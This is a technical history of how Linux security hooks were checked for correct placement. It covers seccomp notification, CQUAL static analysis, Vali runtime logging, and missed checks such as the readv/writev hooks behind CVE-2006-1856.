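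That is a good reason to keep kernel code small, but a weaker reason to use a monitor that may approve one file while the kernel opens another. Moving the check into the kernel doesn't guarantee success, because kernel code can look up an object again after checking it, as a flaw in Linux's file locking showed in 2002.

A designer can also limit what programs may request. Besides excluding threads, Garfinkel considered refusing calls whose arguments lay in shared memory, an approach that needs no kernel changes. Each such limit makes the wrapper easier to get right but prevents more programs from running under it.

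### What the Linux manual says now

Linux has a built-in facility called seccomp for limiting system calls. A process installs a small filter in the kernel, which determines how to handle each call based on its number and the values passed with it. The filter can't follow a pointer to read a file name, so it can't allow one file and refuse another. But this also means a program can't bypass the filter by changing the name after the check.

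Since version 5.0, Linux has also let a filter suspend a call and refer it to another process, the supervisor. The supervisor can read the file name from the program's memory, and since version 5.5 it can tell the kernel to go ahead with the original call. Janus worked in nearly the same way. The Linux man-pages entry for the feature, *seccomp_unotify(2)*, warns that it "must not be used to make security policy decisions about the system call". While the program waits for an answer, an attacker can rewrite the arguments that the supervisor has approved. The program may also be able to avoid the supervisor if its existing filters let it install another filter whose answer takes precedence. *seccomp_unotify.2*, the change by Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk that added the warning, credits Jann Horn of Google with reporting the problem.

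The feature is meant to give programs more access than the kernel would normally allow, the opposite of Janus's purpose. For example, if a program in a container (an isolated environment within a Linux system) lacks permission to mount a disk, the process that manages the container can mount it for the program. The manual says a supervisor should let the original call continue only if the kernel or some other security mechanism would block a harmful version of it.

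Since version 5.9, the supervisor has also been able to open a file itself and place the descriptor in the program, much as Ostia's helper did. It uses its own copy of the name, so the program can't swap the name between the check and the opening. The manual doesn't exempt this method from its warning. It also notes that a signal can interrupt the program's call while the supervisor is still reading the name, and the program may then reuse that memory. After every read, the supervisor must therefore check that the call is still waiting before it acts on what it read.

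## Static analysis of Linux security hooks in 2002

LSM's designers meant their hooks to avoid the double lookup that caused problems in Janus, but a hook protects only the paths that contain it. *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards, 2002) reports that Linux 2.4.16 had 216 LSM hooks. Kernel programmers had placed them by hand. These programmers were skilled, but they could still have missed a path, just as skilled people overlooked a system call in Janus for several years.

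Zhang and colleagues, at IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center, looked for missing hooks with static analysis, which examines code without running it. They used CQUAL, a checking tool for C, the language of most of the Linux kernel. More powerful tools existed, but some were not public, some could not handle the kernel, and others were too complicated to adapt. The team decided that a simple tool was enough because it only had to track whether a hook had checked each object.

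### Type qualifiers

Every variable in a C program has a type, such as a whole number or a pointer to a file record (a pointer is a memory address). If the program passes a number to a function that takes a file record, the compiler can report the mistake before the program runs. A type qualifier adds a property to a type. C has a few built in, such as "const", which prevents the program from changing a variable after giving it a first value.

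CQUAL lets programmers define their own qualifiers, based on a theory that Foster, Fähndrich and Aiken published in *A Theory of Type Qualifiers* (1999). One of the paper's examples is a qualifier for sorted lists. The programmer marks the output of each sorting function as sorted, along with the functions that need a sorted list. The tool infers the qualifiers of the variables in between from how values move through the program, and reports any place where a possibly unsorted list reaches a function that needs a sorted one. It doesn't check that the sorting functions really sort, just as it assumes that a security hook makes a proper check.

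Zhang's team defined two qualifiers, "checked" and "unchecked", with this order:

> checked < unchecked

The program may use a checked object wherever it may use an unchecked one, but not the other way round, just as a square will do wherever a rectangle is acceptable. This order places "checked" below "unchecked". Mathematicians call an order a lattice if any two elements have a lowest element at or above both and a highest element at or below both. CQUAL uses the lowest element at or above both when a function receives a checked object from one caller and an unchecked object from another. It therefore treats the function's parameter as unchecked if even one caller skips the hook, however many others use it.

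### The seven steps on a small function

Suppose a kernel has a function for changing the owner of a file. The kernel's record of the file itself, as distinct from its name, is called an inode. In simplified form, and with the team's annotations added, the code looks like this:

```
set_owner(x: checked inode, user)
    x.owner = user

change_owner(name, user)
    f: unchecked inode = find(name)
    if the hook refuses f, return an error
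    g: checked inode = f
    set_owner(g, user)
```

The original programmer wrote neither the qualifiers nor the variable g, and passed f to set_owner. The kernel was far too large to annotate by hand, so Zhang's team modified GCC, the compiler that builds Linux, to find where the annotations belonged, and wrote scripts to insert them. Their method has seven steps:

1. Find the function in which the variable gets its object. Here it is change_owner, and the scripts mark f as unchecked.
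2. Find the controlled operations. The team counted any reading or writing of a field in one of the protected records. Since set_owner writes the owner field, the scripts mark its parameter x as checked.
3. Find the function that makes the check. This is change_owner again. After the hook, the scripts create g, mark it as checked, and replace every later use of f with g.
4. Verify that the controlled operations inside that function come after the check. If change_owner wrote to f.owner before calling the hook, the write would still use the unchecked variable, and the tool would warn about it.
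5. Verify that the program doesn't put a different object in the variable after the check. If it does, the hook's approval no longer applies, and the analysis starts again from the new assignment.
6. Find every chain of calls from the function where the object enters to a function with a controlled operation. Here change_owner calls set_owner directly, but a chain in the kernel can be much longer.
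7. Verify that every chain contains a check.

CQUAL does the last two steps by carrying the qualifiers along the calls. In the example, g is checked and set_owner requires a checked inode, so there is no error. If another programmer adds a function, reset_owner, that finds an inode and passes it to set_owner without checking it, the scripts mark its variable as unchecked. CQUAL then reports a type error because an unchecked variable reaches a parameter marked as checked, even if nobody has ever called reset_owner or suspected a bug in it.

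The extra variable g is needed because this version of CQUAL was flow-insensitive, so a variable had the same qualifier throughout a function. The variable f could not start as unchecked and become checked after the hook. Replacing f with g on all the later lines is valid only if execution cannot reach those lines without passing the hook. A hook inside an "if" statement might not run, and a loop might carry execution back to a point above it. The team therefore used GCC to map the possible orders of execution in each function and tested for both problems. The vast majority of checks passed, and the team handled the rest by hand.

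### A larger lattice for complete authorization

A single "checked" qualifier is enough to verify complete mediation but not complete authorization, because any hook will satisfy any operation. For example, before removing a file from a directory, the kernel must check three permissions on the directory's inode: to pass through the directory, to write to it, and to remove the file from it.

Zhang's team therefore gave each check its own qualifier and added further qualifiers for combinations. For two checks, A and B, the lattice has four elements:

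> checked for A and B < checked for A < unchecked
>
> checked for A and B < checked for B < unchecked

In the lattice, neither "checked for A" nor "checked for B" is below the other, so the analysis reports an error when an object that has passed only check A reaches an operation that needs check B. An operation that needs both accepts only "checked for A and B". A lattice with every combination of *n* checks would have 2ⁿ elements and could soon become unmanageable, but Jaeger and colleagues found that objects almost always had one check and never more than three.

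Finding out which checks an operation needs is harder. The team took this information from a separate tool that recorded the checks the running kernel made, and in June 2002 they were still writing the scripts to feed it into CQUAL. CQUAL could set a requirement only for a whole function, so if just one branch needed an extra check, someone had to annotate that branch by hand.

### From 524 errors to 126

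The team protected twelve types of kernel record. Eight were files, inodes, superblocks (records of mounted file systems), tasks (records of processes), kernel modules, network devices, sockets and the buffers that hold network packets. The other four were for communication between processes: messages, message queues, semaphores and shared memory. They analysed four subsystems of Linux 2.4.9 with the LSM patch of 4 September 2001. On a 667 MHz Pentium III, the kernel builds took about 30 minutes, the annotation scripts about one minute and CQUAL about ten.

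CQUAL reported 524 path errors. Each is a distinct chain of calls through which an unchecked object reaches a function that requires a checked one. The team then looked for functions that required a checked object without good reason:

| Subsystem | Path errors at first | After removing safe functions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 73 | 37 | 49% |
| Memory management | 18 | 14 | 22% |
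| Networking | 431 | 73 | 83% |
| Inter-process communication | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Total | 524 | 126 | 76% |

Zhang and colleagues called a function safe if it changed a protected record only to update its count of users or set its initial values. To find these functions, they modified CQUAL slightly to print the chain behind each error, then examined the functions where the chains ended. There were far fewer of these functions than errors, because many chains can end at the same frequently called function. They then stopped requiring a checked object for the safe functions and reran the analysis.

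Their list has 19 safe functions, of which 13 belong to the file system, three to memory management and three to networking. The networking functions remove a packet buffer from a queue, add one to a queue and reserve space in one. Code throughout the network system does these things constantly, which is probably why dropping the requirement from these three functions removed 358 networking errors, nine-tenths of the total reduction. The 13 file-system functions accounted for only 36. Without networking, the number of errors falls from 93 to 53, or by 43%. The overall reduction of 76% therefore depends heavily on how Linux handles packets.

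Calling a function safe is also a human judgement. One function on the list kills a process when the machine runs out of memory. It neither counts users nor sets initial values, so it is presumably there because the kernel starts the operation itself. A function can stop being safe when a programmer changes it. Jaeger and colleagues planned for this by having the tools flag any safe function that gained a new controlled operation.

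### Why the errors arose

Some errors arose because the kernel checked one variable and then used another. For example, when a process asks to change a file's attributes, the hook receives a dentry, the kernel's record of a name in a directory. The kernel then changes the inode that the dentry points to. CQUAL could not tell that the two were linked. Jaeger and colleagues considered these errors false positives because user programs cannot make a dentry point to a different inode. Zhang's paper was more cautious, leaving open whether such errors could lead to attacks and warning that the practice complicated the code and made races more likely.

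In other cases the kernel changed an object with no check at all. For example, when kernel code has finished with an inode, it calls a function that lowers the inode's count of users and releases the inode if the count reaches zero. No hook guards this function or needs to, but CQUAL could not distinguish such bookkeeping from a change that a policy should control. Reads of memory-mapped files, which the runtime study also had to consider, were a less clear-cut case in the same category.

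The remaining category was operations that the kernel starts itself, without a system call. One example is writing a core dump, the memory image of a crashed process, which Garfinkel had listed among the indirect ways to create a file. LSM checked the creation of this file but not the kernel's later seeks and writes in it, each of which would have needed a check if an ordinary process had made it.

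It is debatable whether the core dump also needed the security hooks. The kernel controls the writing, so the process cannot choose an arbitrary place in the file, but the process supplies the data. Kernel developers had already put some limits on operations of this kind, which Zhang's team took as evidence that the operations were security-sensitive. The team had not fully examined the kernel-initiated paths when they published, and some of the 126 remaining errors came from those paths. The removal of the seek hook that October ended the inconsistency over seeks.

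### The file-locking flaw

An attacker could exploit one of the errors. A process can lock a file by passing the file's descriptor number to the system call fcntl. The kernel used that number to look up the file's record, which it gave to the hook. If the hook approved, the kernel passed the number, not the record, to the locking function, which looked up the file again. If the process changed which file the number referred to between the two lookups, the kernel would lock a file that no hook had checked. This matters because some programs, including versions of the standard login program, need to lock shared system files to work.

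Janus had a similar gap between its own lookup and the kernel's, but here both lookups took place inside the kernel, during one system call. Linux without LSM was not vulnerable, because its ordinary validation came after the second lookup. LSM introduced the vulnerability by placing its only check on this operation before that lookup.

A test that ran ordinary programs would probably have missed the flaw, because such programs don't change what a descriptor refers to between the check and the second lookup. The static analysis could detect it because the second lookup stored its result in a new variable that no hook had checked.

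Antony Edwards, one of the paper's authors, posted a patch to the LSM mailing list in January 2002. In February Chris Wright, the first author of the LSM paper, listed a new hook for these locks in the release note *2002_02_25 patch against 2.4.18* (Wright 2002) and credited it to Edwards and himself. Wright had also proposed in January that the main kernel remove the second lookup and pass the record it already had. In June Rothwell (2002) sent Linus Torvalds a patch that did this, *fcntl_[sg]etlk() only need the file*, and it entered the main kernel. Passing the record is the more thorough repair because it removes the second lookup, which could find a different file.

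The new hook, added to repair a missed check, needed repairs as well. Matthew Wilcox, a kernel developer, submitted a correction titled *LSM file locking patch is bogus*. He found that another locking call passed the hook the wrong form of the command. He also added a call to the hook for leases, another type of lock, which the developers had left out.

### How far the analysis verified mediation

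Zhang and colleagues wrote that they could "verify complete mediation of operations on key kernel data structures". This can't be strictly true, because 126 errors remained, each a path on which CQUAL found no check, and most of them still needed an explanation. A weaker reading is that CQUAL would report every path without a check, and people would then separate the real flaws from the false positives. This would still be very useful, but it requires the tool never to miss such a path.

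The team's statements differ on whether its method could miss errors. Jaeger and colleagues described extra analyses intended to make the method sound, meaning that it misses no type errors. Three months earlier, in *Gaining and Maintaining Confidence in Operating Systems Security*, Jaeger, Edwards and Zhang (2002) had claimed only that the analysis missed no errors within its scope, and had called perfect static verification of a kernel written in C and assembler impossible. The narrower claim is closer to the truth, but the analysis had gaps even within its intended scope.

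The analysis did not cover global variables, which any function can use. They made up less than 2% of the controlled objects, but a single global variable can give access to many objects. For example, the kernel process that frees memory reaches inodes through a global list of superblocks.

Structure fields caused a more serious problem. Kernel structures contain pointers to other structures, as a dentry contains a pointer to an inode. Suppose a variable holds a checked inode, and the program then replaces it with an inode taken from some dentry. The field in the dentry has no qualifier, so CQUAL infers one that fits, treats the new inode as checked, and reports no error. This defeats the fifth of the seven steps. The team knew they could fix this by marking such fields as unchecked whenever the program read them, but they had not yet done so. The analysis therefore seems unsound, and the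 team acknowledged that it still missed errors for this reason.

Type casts, which tell C to treat a value as having a different type, could hide errors in the same way. A script handled explicit casts by marking their results as unchecked, but the analysis still could not detect code that reached a protected record through an unrelated type, such as a pointer to plain characters. Jaeger and colleagues assumed that kernel developers would not do this. It is reasonable to trust developers not to sabotage the kernel, but they could still make the kind of mistakes the analysis was meant to find.

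Because CQUAL was flow-insensitive, part of the argument relied on work done outside it. CQUAL's theory covered how qualifiers moved between functions. Within a function, the result depended on the compiler's control-flow graph, scripts that replaced variables by matching text, and some manual work. These may all have been correct, but CQUAL's theory could not guarantee it.

The work is therefore better as a search for flaws than as a proof that none remained. The team was surprised to find only a couple of exploitable errors, and Jaeger and colleagues counted just one new exploitable flaw, partly because they had run their runtime tool first.

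Jaeger and colleagues reran the analysis on Linux 2.4.18 with only small changes, though identifying false positives still took work. They proposed adding the analysis to the kernel's build process, which would take about ten more minutes. Each set of errors would be compared with those that experts had already classified, so developers would have to look only at new ones. Even an imperfect tool can be valuable for this, because a change to the kernel can open a route around a hook that was correctly placed at the last audit.

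Some of the weaknesses were also specific to that version of CQUAL, not to type qualifiers in general. In *Finding User/Kernel Pointer Bugs with Type Inference*, Johnson and Wagner (2004) made its treatment of structures more precise and let it distinguish between calls to the same function. They were looking for places where the kernel unsafely handles a pointer from a user program, which is a different kind of mistake. They found 17 exploitable bugs in Linux, several of which careful manual audits or other tools had missed. Later researchers used tools that covered the whole kernel to look for missing permission checks again.

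### A flow-sensitive version on MINIX 3

*Applying Flow-sensitive CQUAL to Verify MINIX Authorization Check Placement* (Fraser, Petroni and Arbaugh, 2006) used a newer version of CQUAL that could change a variable's qualifier partway through a function. A variable could start as unchecked and become checked after the authorization check, without a substitute variable. If one path skipped the check, CQUAL treated the variable as possibly unchecked after the paths rejoined. It could therefore find missing checks within a function as well as between functions, whereas the Linux team had needed separate compiler analyses to cover both.

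The researchers applied CQUAL to MINIX 3.1.1, an operating system with a very small kernel. Separate programs called servers do most of its work, and most of its access checks, outside the kernel. The analysis covered three servers: the file system, the process manager and the data store, about 25,000 lines of code in total after preprocessing. CQUAL finished in under three seconds, but the code needed 873 automatic annotations and 198 manual ones.

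The manual work was necessary because MINIX had nothing like LSM's hooks. Its checks were often ordinary comparisons, such as whether the requesting user owned the file, and no script could easily distinguish them from the program's other comparisons. In 19 of the 23 annotated services, neither the check nor the operation it guarded was in its own function, so someone had to find and mark both. In 11 of those 19, the two marks were on adjacent lines, and a person could have verified the order just by reading the code. Linux's hooks were much easier to analyse because a compiler can find every call to a known function.

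Fraser and colleagues also had trouble with missing qualifiers, and called CQUAL "insecure by default". If the program assigned an unannotated value to a variable marked unchecked, CQUAL dropped the mark and could later infer that the variable was checked. Early in the study, they missed a call in the code that sends signals to processes because of this, and later found it by hand. They suggested a mode that would assume every unannotated object was unchecked, so that a forgotten annotation would produce a false positive instead of hiding a flaw, but they did not know how usable it would be.

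Fraser and colleagues found one check-to-use gap, in the MINIX 3.1.1 process manager. Before running a program for a user, the process manager temporarily took on the user's identity and checked by name whether the user could access the program's file. It then returned to full privileges and opened the file by name again. MINIX 3.1.1 had no symbolic links, so a user could not exploit the bug by redirecting the name between the two steps, but its developers planned to add symbolic links in the next release. Fraser and colleagues noticed the bug while reading the code to decide where to put their annotations. CQUAL did not report it, although they cited the discovery as evidence of the tool's effectiveness.

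## Comparing checks on a running kernel in 2002

CQUAL couldn't work out which checks an operation needed, so the same three IBM researchers used Vali, a tool they had built earlier that records what the kernel does as it runs. They logged each controlled operation with the checks the kernel had made on its object, and looked for the same operation appearing with different checks. Edwards and colleagues assumed that LSM's programmers had put most hooks in the right places, so they didn't try to write down the correct checks for every operation in advance.

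The system call fcntl, which carries out various commands on an open file, is a good example. One command sets the file's owner, which here means the process that the kernel signals about input and output on the file. Another command removes a lease, and in doing so the kernel resets the owner to zero. The log contained this difference:

| Command | New value of the owner field | General fcntl check | Owner check |
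|---|---|---|---|
| Set the owner | The process that the caller names | Yes | Yes |
| Remove a lease | Zero | Yes | No |

Both commands change the same field, but only one has to pass the owner check. The researchers couldn't tell from the log which row was right, so they read the kernel's code and concluded that the second command lacked a check.

### Recording operations and checks

The team ran Linux 2.4.16 with the LSM patch of 10 December 2001. They modified GCC to insert a call to a logging function before any statement that read or wrote a field in a protected record. The protected records were files, inodes, superblocks, tasks, sockets and network packet buffers. Logging the checks was easier because LSM already calls the loaded module at every hook, so Vali's module only had to record the check and the object.

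The researchers also had to match each log entry with a system call, because a check made during one call doesn't authorize an operation in another. Several processes can be inside the kernel at once, so their entries can be mixed together in the log. Vali labelled each entry with the address of the kernel stack in use (an area of memory for temporary data) and recorded when each call began and ended. This was enough to separate the calls, because two calls on the same stack never interleave.

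The tool could miss some accesses. If code stored the address of a field and later used it to write to the field, the tool might log only the first step, as a read. The researchers had the compiler detect such code and found few enough patterns to handle as special cases.

To exercise the kernel, they ran three copies of LMBench, a benchmark of common system operations, alongside a vulnerability scanner called SAINT and a build of the kernel. They also used the system normally, and wrote test programs when an anomaly looked suspicious. A quick LMBench run took 3 minutes 4 seconds on an unmodified kernel and 3 minutes 24 seconds on the instrumented one, a slowdown of slightly over 10%. The instrumented kernel logged only one system call in 20, because a fuller log would have grown faster than the disk could store it.

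Sampling probably did little harm with LMBench, which makes the same calls many times, but it could easily miss a rare call. LMBench ran only about 20% of the kernel's code, which was a bigger limitation. The team analysed only the file system's checks in detail and took an initial look at those on tasks. The results are therefore not evidence about the network hooks, even though Vali could log socket and packet operations.

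### When different checks are a mistake

Many differences are legitimate. Opening a file to write to it should need a different permission from opening it to read. Edwards and colleagues therefore listed eight things that the required checks might depend on, from the broadest to the narrowest:

1. the system call
2. the inputs to the call
3. the type of record
4. the particular object
5. the field, and whether the kernel reads or writes it
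6. the function that contains the operation
7. the position of the operation within that function
8. the path by which the kernel reached the operation

The tool first compares the checks on all the operations in a system call. If they are the same, a person needs to verify only one set. If not, the tool divides the operations by the call's inputs, then by type of record, and so on until all the operations in each group have the same checks. A person then decides whether each group's checks are correct.

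The researchers always treated a dependence on the last two items as an anomaly. The path that the kernel takes to an operation must not change the checks the operation needs, and neither must the operation's position within a function. To put these two invariants in symbols, let *r* and *s* be two logged runs of controlled operations. *E* is the event, meaning the system call and any inputs that affect permissions. *C* is the exact operation in the code, *F* is the function that contains it, *M* is the field and type of access, and *A* is the set of checks:

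> Path: if E(r) = E(s) and C(r) = C(s), then A(r) = A(s).
>
> Position: if E(r) = E(s), F(r) = F(s) and M(r) = M(s), then A(r) = A(s).

Suppose the kernel can reach a line that changes an inode through two chains of functions, and only one chain contains the hook. The line then runs with different checks depending on the chain, which violates the path invariant. It also violates the position invariant, because a single operation always has the same function and field. The position invariant is stronger because it is also violated when two separate lines in one function change the same field and only one has a hook before it.

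Both invariants depend on a sensible definition of an event. Only a few of the system calls that Edwards and colleagues examined, such as open and fcntl, needed different checks for different inputs, and the team expected more mistakes in these because they were more complicated. The lease flaw violates neither invariant, since setting an owner and removing a lease are different events. The team found it by comparing groups that changed the same field. They classified all their published findings at these broader levels, so comparing groups contributed more to the findings than the two strict invariants did.

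It also produced false alarms. During a read, for example, the kernel checked the file and its inode for read permission but did not check the inode of the directory containing the file. The kernel used the directory's inode to find out whether to notify another program of the read. Since it does this only after authorizing the read, the researchers decided the existing check was enough.

### Commands that skipped a check

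One flaw was in setgroups16, an old system call that sets a process's groups, which Linux uses to decide what the process may access. Linux once stored user and group numbers in 16 bits and later moved to 32, but it kept the old calls so that old programs would still run. Most of the old calls convert their numbers and then call the new version, which contains the hook. But setgroups16 takes an array of numbers, and it was easier not to convert the array, so the call changed the process's groups itself and never reached the hook.

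The standard C library then had no function for this call, so the team had to write a test program in assembler. Ordinary software was unlikely to expose the flaw, but an attacker could have written a similar program.

The file-owner flaw had several variants. Both the lease command and the driver for TUN devices, which are network interfaces run by ordinary programs, let a process make itself the owner without the owner check. The researchers also found that another fcntl command could change which signal the kernel sends without that check. The fcntl cases are failures of complete authorization rather than complete mediation, because the commands passed the general fcntl check.

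A missing owner check matters because the kernel may send the signal much later. According to the Linux kernel's *LSM* (2002), the patch that added the file hooks to Linux 2.5.27 that July, the owner hook lets a security module save information about the owner and use it later to decide whether to allow the signal. If a command changes the owner without calling the hook, the module may decide using outdated information.

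After discussion with the researchers, the LSM developers patched the call for setting groups and fixed the owner and signal flaws. Jaeger and colleagues counted five significant anomalies, four of which developers had fixed. The July patch called the owner hook in four places, each just before nearly identical lines that set the owner. A patch in August replaced copies of this code with calls to one shared function. This is sturdier because a programmer who uses the shared function can't forget the hook.

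Problems with this hook remained. Salaün (2024) reported in *fs,security* that for TUN devices, terminals and directory notifications, the kernel could call the hook and then leave the owner unchanged, so the module would record a change that never happened. Two simultaneous commands to set the owner could also leave the module's record inconsistent with the kernel's, because the kernel called the hook before taking the lock that protected the owner field. The merged version, the Linux kernel's *fs*, keeps the two records consistent.

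### Memory-mapped files

The anomaly the developers left unpatched concerned files that a process maps into its memory. Normally a process makes a system call for each read, and LSM checks permission when the process opens the file and again on every read. LSM repeats the check because the permission granted at opening may no longer be valid. The process or the file may have received a new security label, a different process may be using the open file, or an administrator may have changed the policy.

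A process reads a mapped file as if it were ordinary memory. When it first reads a part that isn't in its memory yet, the processor raises a page fault and the kernel supplies the data. Edwards and colleagues found no read check at this point, so a process that had mapped a file could keep reading it after losing permission. The mapping acts like a stored result of an earlier check, and Saltzer and Schroeder had warned in 1975 that a system must update such results when permissions change.

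The developers decided that nobody should memory-map a file that requires read authorization. This makes more sense as a rule for files that need a fresh check on every read, because taken literally it would rule out mapping almost any protected file, including the shared libraries that Linux maps to run programs. In the July patch, the description of the hook that checks each read and write stated that the hook did not cover mapped files and added, "Security modules must handle this separately if they need such revalidation."

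Edwards and colleagues don't explain the decision, but one likely reason is that a hook in the page-fault code would have closed only part of the gap. Once the data is in the process's memory, the processor can read it again without involving the kernel. To withdraw access when permissions changed, the kernel would have to find and remove the existing mappings, which is much more work than adding a hook. LSM did have a hook for the request to map a file, so a module could refuse the mapping at the start.

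Security-Enhanced Linux could not use this hook to enforce the rule properly until 2017, because its policies did not distinguish mapping a file from reading it. A National Security Agency patch that the project accepted then added a separate permission for mapping (Smalley, 2017). This let an administrator allow a program to read a file through system calls, with a check each time, but forbid it to map the file. The separate permission is useful when a file gets a new label at each stage of processing and the new label should end the previous program's access.

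Smalley said this was not a complete solution. A system call that has already passed its check can still finish transferring data after the label changes. The administrator must also write the policy carefully so that no program has permission to map the files in question. Smalley considered the remaining gap less worrying than a mapping that a program could use indefinitely.

### Runtime and static analysis compared

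A static tool can examine code that nobody has run, including error handling and rarely used drivers. Vali could report only on code that ran during the tests and whose system calls were in the sample. Better benchmarks would help, but the team considered writing them an unsolved problem. Even tests that ran all the code could have missed the file-locking race.

The coverage of static analysis came with false positives, starting with 524 path errors. Some static warnings concern paths that the kernel can never take, whereas every sequence in Vali's log had happened. Some differences in the log were still harmless, and people had to write rules defining which events should have the same checks. Jaeger and colleagues expected writing these rules to require deep knowledge of the kernel. They reported more success with the runtime tool than with CQUAL, and attributed it to being able to focus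 on a small set of operations. The comparison isn't quite fair to CQUAL, because they ran it second.

Vali's greatest advantage was finding out which checks an operation needed. In the lease example, CQUAL's simple "checked" qualifier would have accepted the file because it had passed the general fcntl check. The UC Riverside lecture slides from 2025 therefore recommend runtime analysis for finding missing hooks in operations that should have two or more.

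Comparing log entries cannot reveal a missing check if the kernel omits it every time, because the entries all agree and the tool has no anomaly to report. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledged this, but expected that people could find such omissions by reviewing the groups of operations and their checks. That is plausible for a well-understood file system, where reviewers would notice a group with no checks, but less so for a new subsystem whose programmers have left out the same hook everywhere.

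The team proposed using the two methods in turn. CQUAL would first find objects with no check, and the researchers would write test programs for any suspicious paths. They would then run these programs and the benchmarks under Vali to establish the required checks. CQUAL would search the whole kernel for operations that lacked those checks, and the researchers would add any new test programs to the runtime tests. However, a mistake in the runtime results could carry through the process, because CQUAL would treat an incomplete set of checks as the full requirement.

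They also wanted kernel developers to repeat the runtime analysis after changing the code. Vali could leave line numbers out of its results, so moving a few lines would not by itself produce a warning. Developers would need only a quick look at a new operation with the same checks as an existing group, but they would need to properly review an operation that moved to a group with different checks. The tools could build the instrumented kernel automatically, but in June 2002 someone still had to run the tests.

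In *Consistency analysis of authorization hook placement in the Linux security modules framework*, Jaeger, Edwards and Zhang (2004) added a static version of the comparison, which does not require a running kernel. Later researchers inferred required checks across the whole kernel.

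## Checks lost in a rewrite and absent from a new interface: readv, writev and io_uring

In June 2002 Jaeger and colleagues warned that changes to the Linux kernel could leave LSM's hooks in the wrong places, letting operations run without the checks that used to precede them. About five months later this happened to two system calls, readv and writev, and nobody noticed until 2005.

An ordinary read copies data from a file into one block of the program's memory. With readv, a program can fill several blocks in one call, and with writev it can write from several. Both calls had hooks when LSM entered the main kernel, according to *Complete coverage in Linux security modules* (2005), an article on the Linux news site LWN. A later rewrite of the code left the hooks out, apparently around version 2.5.47, released in November 2002. The stable 2.6 series began a year later, so its kernels lacked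 the checks from the start. A process with an open file could use these calls to read or write it, and the loaded security module could not block them.

### Why testing did not show the loss

Ordinary tests could not have exposed the missing hooks, because a missing hook changes the result only when the security policy would have refused the request. A test of readv checks that the right data arrives in the right blocks of memory, and the rewritten code did that correctly.

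Even a test of the policy would probably have missed the flaw. If a policy forbids a program to read a file, the security module normally stops the program from opening it, so the program never gets a descriptor to use with readv. To find the flaw, a tester would have had to let a program open a file, revoke its permission to read it, and then check whether readv still worked.

LWN considered the practical effect minimal because any decent module checks access when a program opens a file, so the unchecked calls did not give a program access to files it could not open. That is a fair judgement for most systems, but a process that lost its permission after opening a file could keep using the file through these calls, as it could through a memory mapping.

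Others took the flaw a little more seriously. MITRE's public catalogue of security flaws lists it as CVE-2006-1856. According to the description there, which Herr (2018) copied into Red Hat's bug tracker, attackers might be able to bypass intended access restrictions. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, rated the impact as moderate.

LWN was more worried about how easily the mistake had happened. Most kernel developers were only vaguely aware of LSM, very few knew how to write a hook call, and the rules for placing hooks were poorly documented. LWN asked how much confidence the more complicated paths deserved if a check could go missing from a fairly simple system call for almost three years.

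### Repairing each copy of the code

Kostik Belousov found the problem and reported it to Red Hat, where he was advised to post it to the LSM mailing list. His patch, *readv/writev syscalls are not checked by lsm* (Belousov, 2005), is dated 28 September 2005, and Chris Wright committed it the next day. The patch added three lines. Because readv and writev go through the same function, one call to the file permission hook was enough, requesting read or write permission depending on the direction of the transfer.

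The patch missed a second copy of the code. A 64-bit kernel can run programs compiled for 32-bit processors. Their memory addresses are half as long, so the list of blocks they pass to readv has a different layout. Linux had a separate function for these programs, and it had no hook either. Al Viro, a kernel developer, spotted the omission in the spring of 2006. On 27 April, Kroah-Hartman (2006) sent out the fix, *LSM: add missing hook to do_compat_readv_writev()*, for review before its inclusion in the stable kernels.

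Users got the repairs at different times. Jones (2005) added the first repair to Fedora Core 3, a free Linux distribution, on 5 November 2005. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 still had neither in May 2006, when Baron (2006) submitted a patch for both in *CVE-2006-1856 LSM missing readv/writev*. Red Hat released the patch on 24 May, nearly eight months after Belousov's original fix.

Checks were also missing from other less common versions of calls. In January 2005 Tsirkin (2005), in *compat_ioctl call seems to miss a security hook*, had proposed adding a hook to the 32-bit version of ioctl, a system call that sends commands to particular devices. In October Wright (2005), in *LSM update, another missing hook*, told Torvalds about another missing check that Belousov had found. Linux's calls for asynchronous input and output, which let a program keep working while the kernel reads or writes for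 it, bypassed the security module. The repair took six lines. One of the flaws found in 2002, in the old call for setting a process's groups, was of the same kind.

### The regression tests proposed in 2002

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. Before the readv rewrite, Jaeger and colleagues had proposed regression tests for hooks, using both CQUAL and their runtime tool, Vali.

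Besides new errors and changes to safe functions, CQUAL would report changes to manually annotated functions, since the annotations might no longer be right. It would also report any new shortest path to an error that experts had already examined. The readv rewrite should have produced a warning, because it created a path for a file record to reach input and output code without a check.

Vali could group operations regardless of which functions contained them, as long as the required checks were the same throughout. This is useful after a rewrite, when the old functions may no longer exist. Developers would have seen the operations of the rewritten readv move to a different group, but only if one of the test programs called readv.

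They also wanted each hook to be easy to match to the operation it guards. Otherwise, they warned, even a trivial change to the source could disable the hook. This is good advice for any code that many people edit, and following it requires no special tool.

Kernel developers needed to be able to run the tests, but in June 2002 the tools were not open source, and the researchers were still trying to get approval to release them. Three years later, LWN was still calling for an automated audit and suggested adapting sparse, a tool kernel developers already had for checking their code.

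### Working out where the hooks should go

If a program could work out where the hooks belong, developers could run it again after each rewrite. Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha (2005) tried to build such a tool, TAHOE, in *Automatic Placement of Authorization Hooks in the Linux Security Modules Framework*. They gave it a kernel with no hooks and the source code of a security module, in this case Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux). The module authorizes operations that the kernel performs, such as "write to a directory". TAHOE used a list of 504 such operations, which the researchers took from existing security modules.

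TAHOE first analyses the module to find which operations each hook authorizes and under what conditions. For example, SELinux's general permission hook authorizes writing to a directory only if the kernel calls it with a request for write permission.

Next, TAHOE works out which operations each kernel function performs. The kernel's code has no labels for this, so the researchers wrote rules, which they called idioms, that describe what the kernel typically does to its records during an operation. Two of them, in words, are:

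The function that removes a directory sets an inode's size to zero and lowers its link count, while the function that removes a file lowers the link count but does not set the size to zero.

The link count is the number of directory entries that refer to the inode. The code for an idiom may be spread over several functions, so TAHOE combines its results for a function with its results for that function's callees. The researchers spent about a week writing roughly 100 idioms for files and networking.

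Finally, TAHOE chooses a set of hooks that together authorize everything a function does. Removing a directory involves searching its parent directory, writing to the parent and removing the entry. SELinux's hook for directory removal covers the search and the removal, and the general permission hook covers the writing, so TAHOE chooses both. Finding the smallest such set is hard in general (NP-complete), but few hooks apply to any one function, so a simple method is good enough. TAHOE then places the hooks as close as it can to the code that performs the operations.

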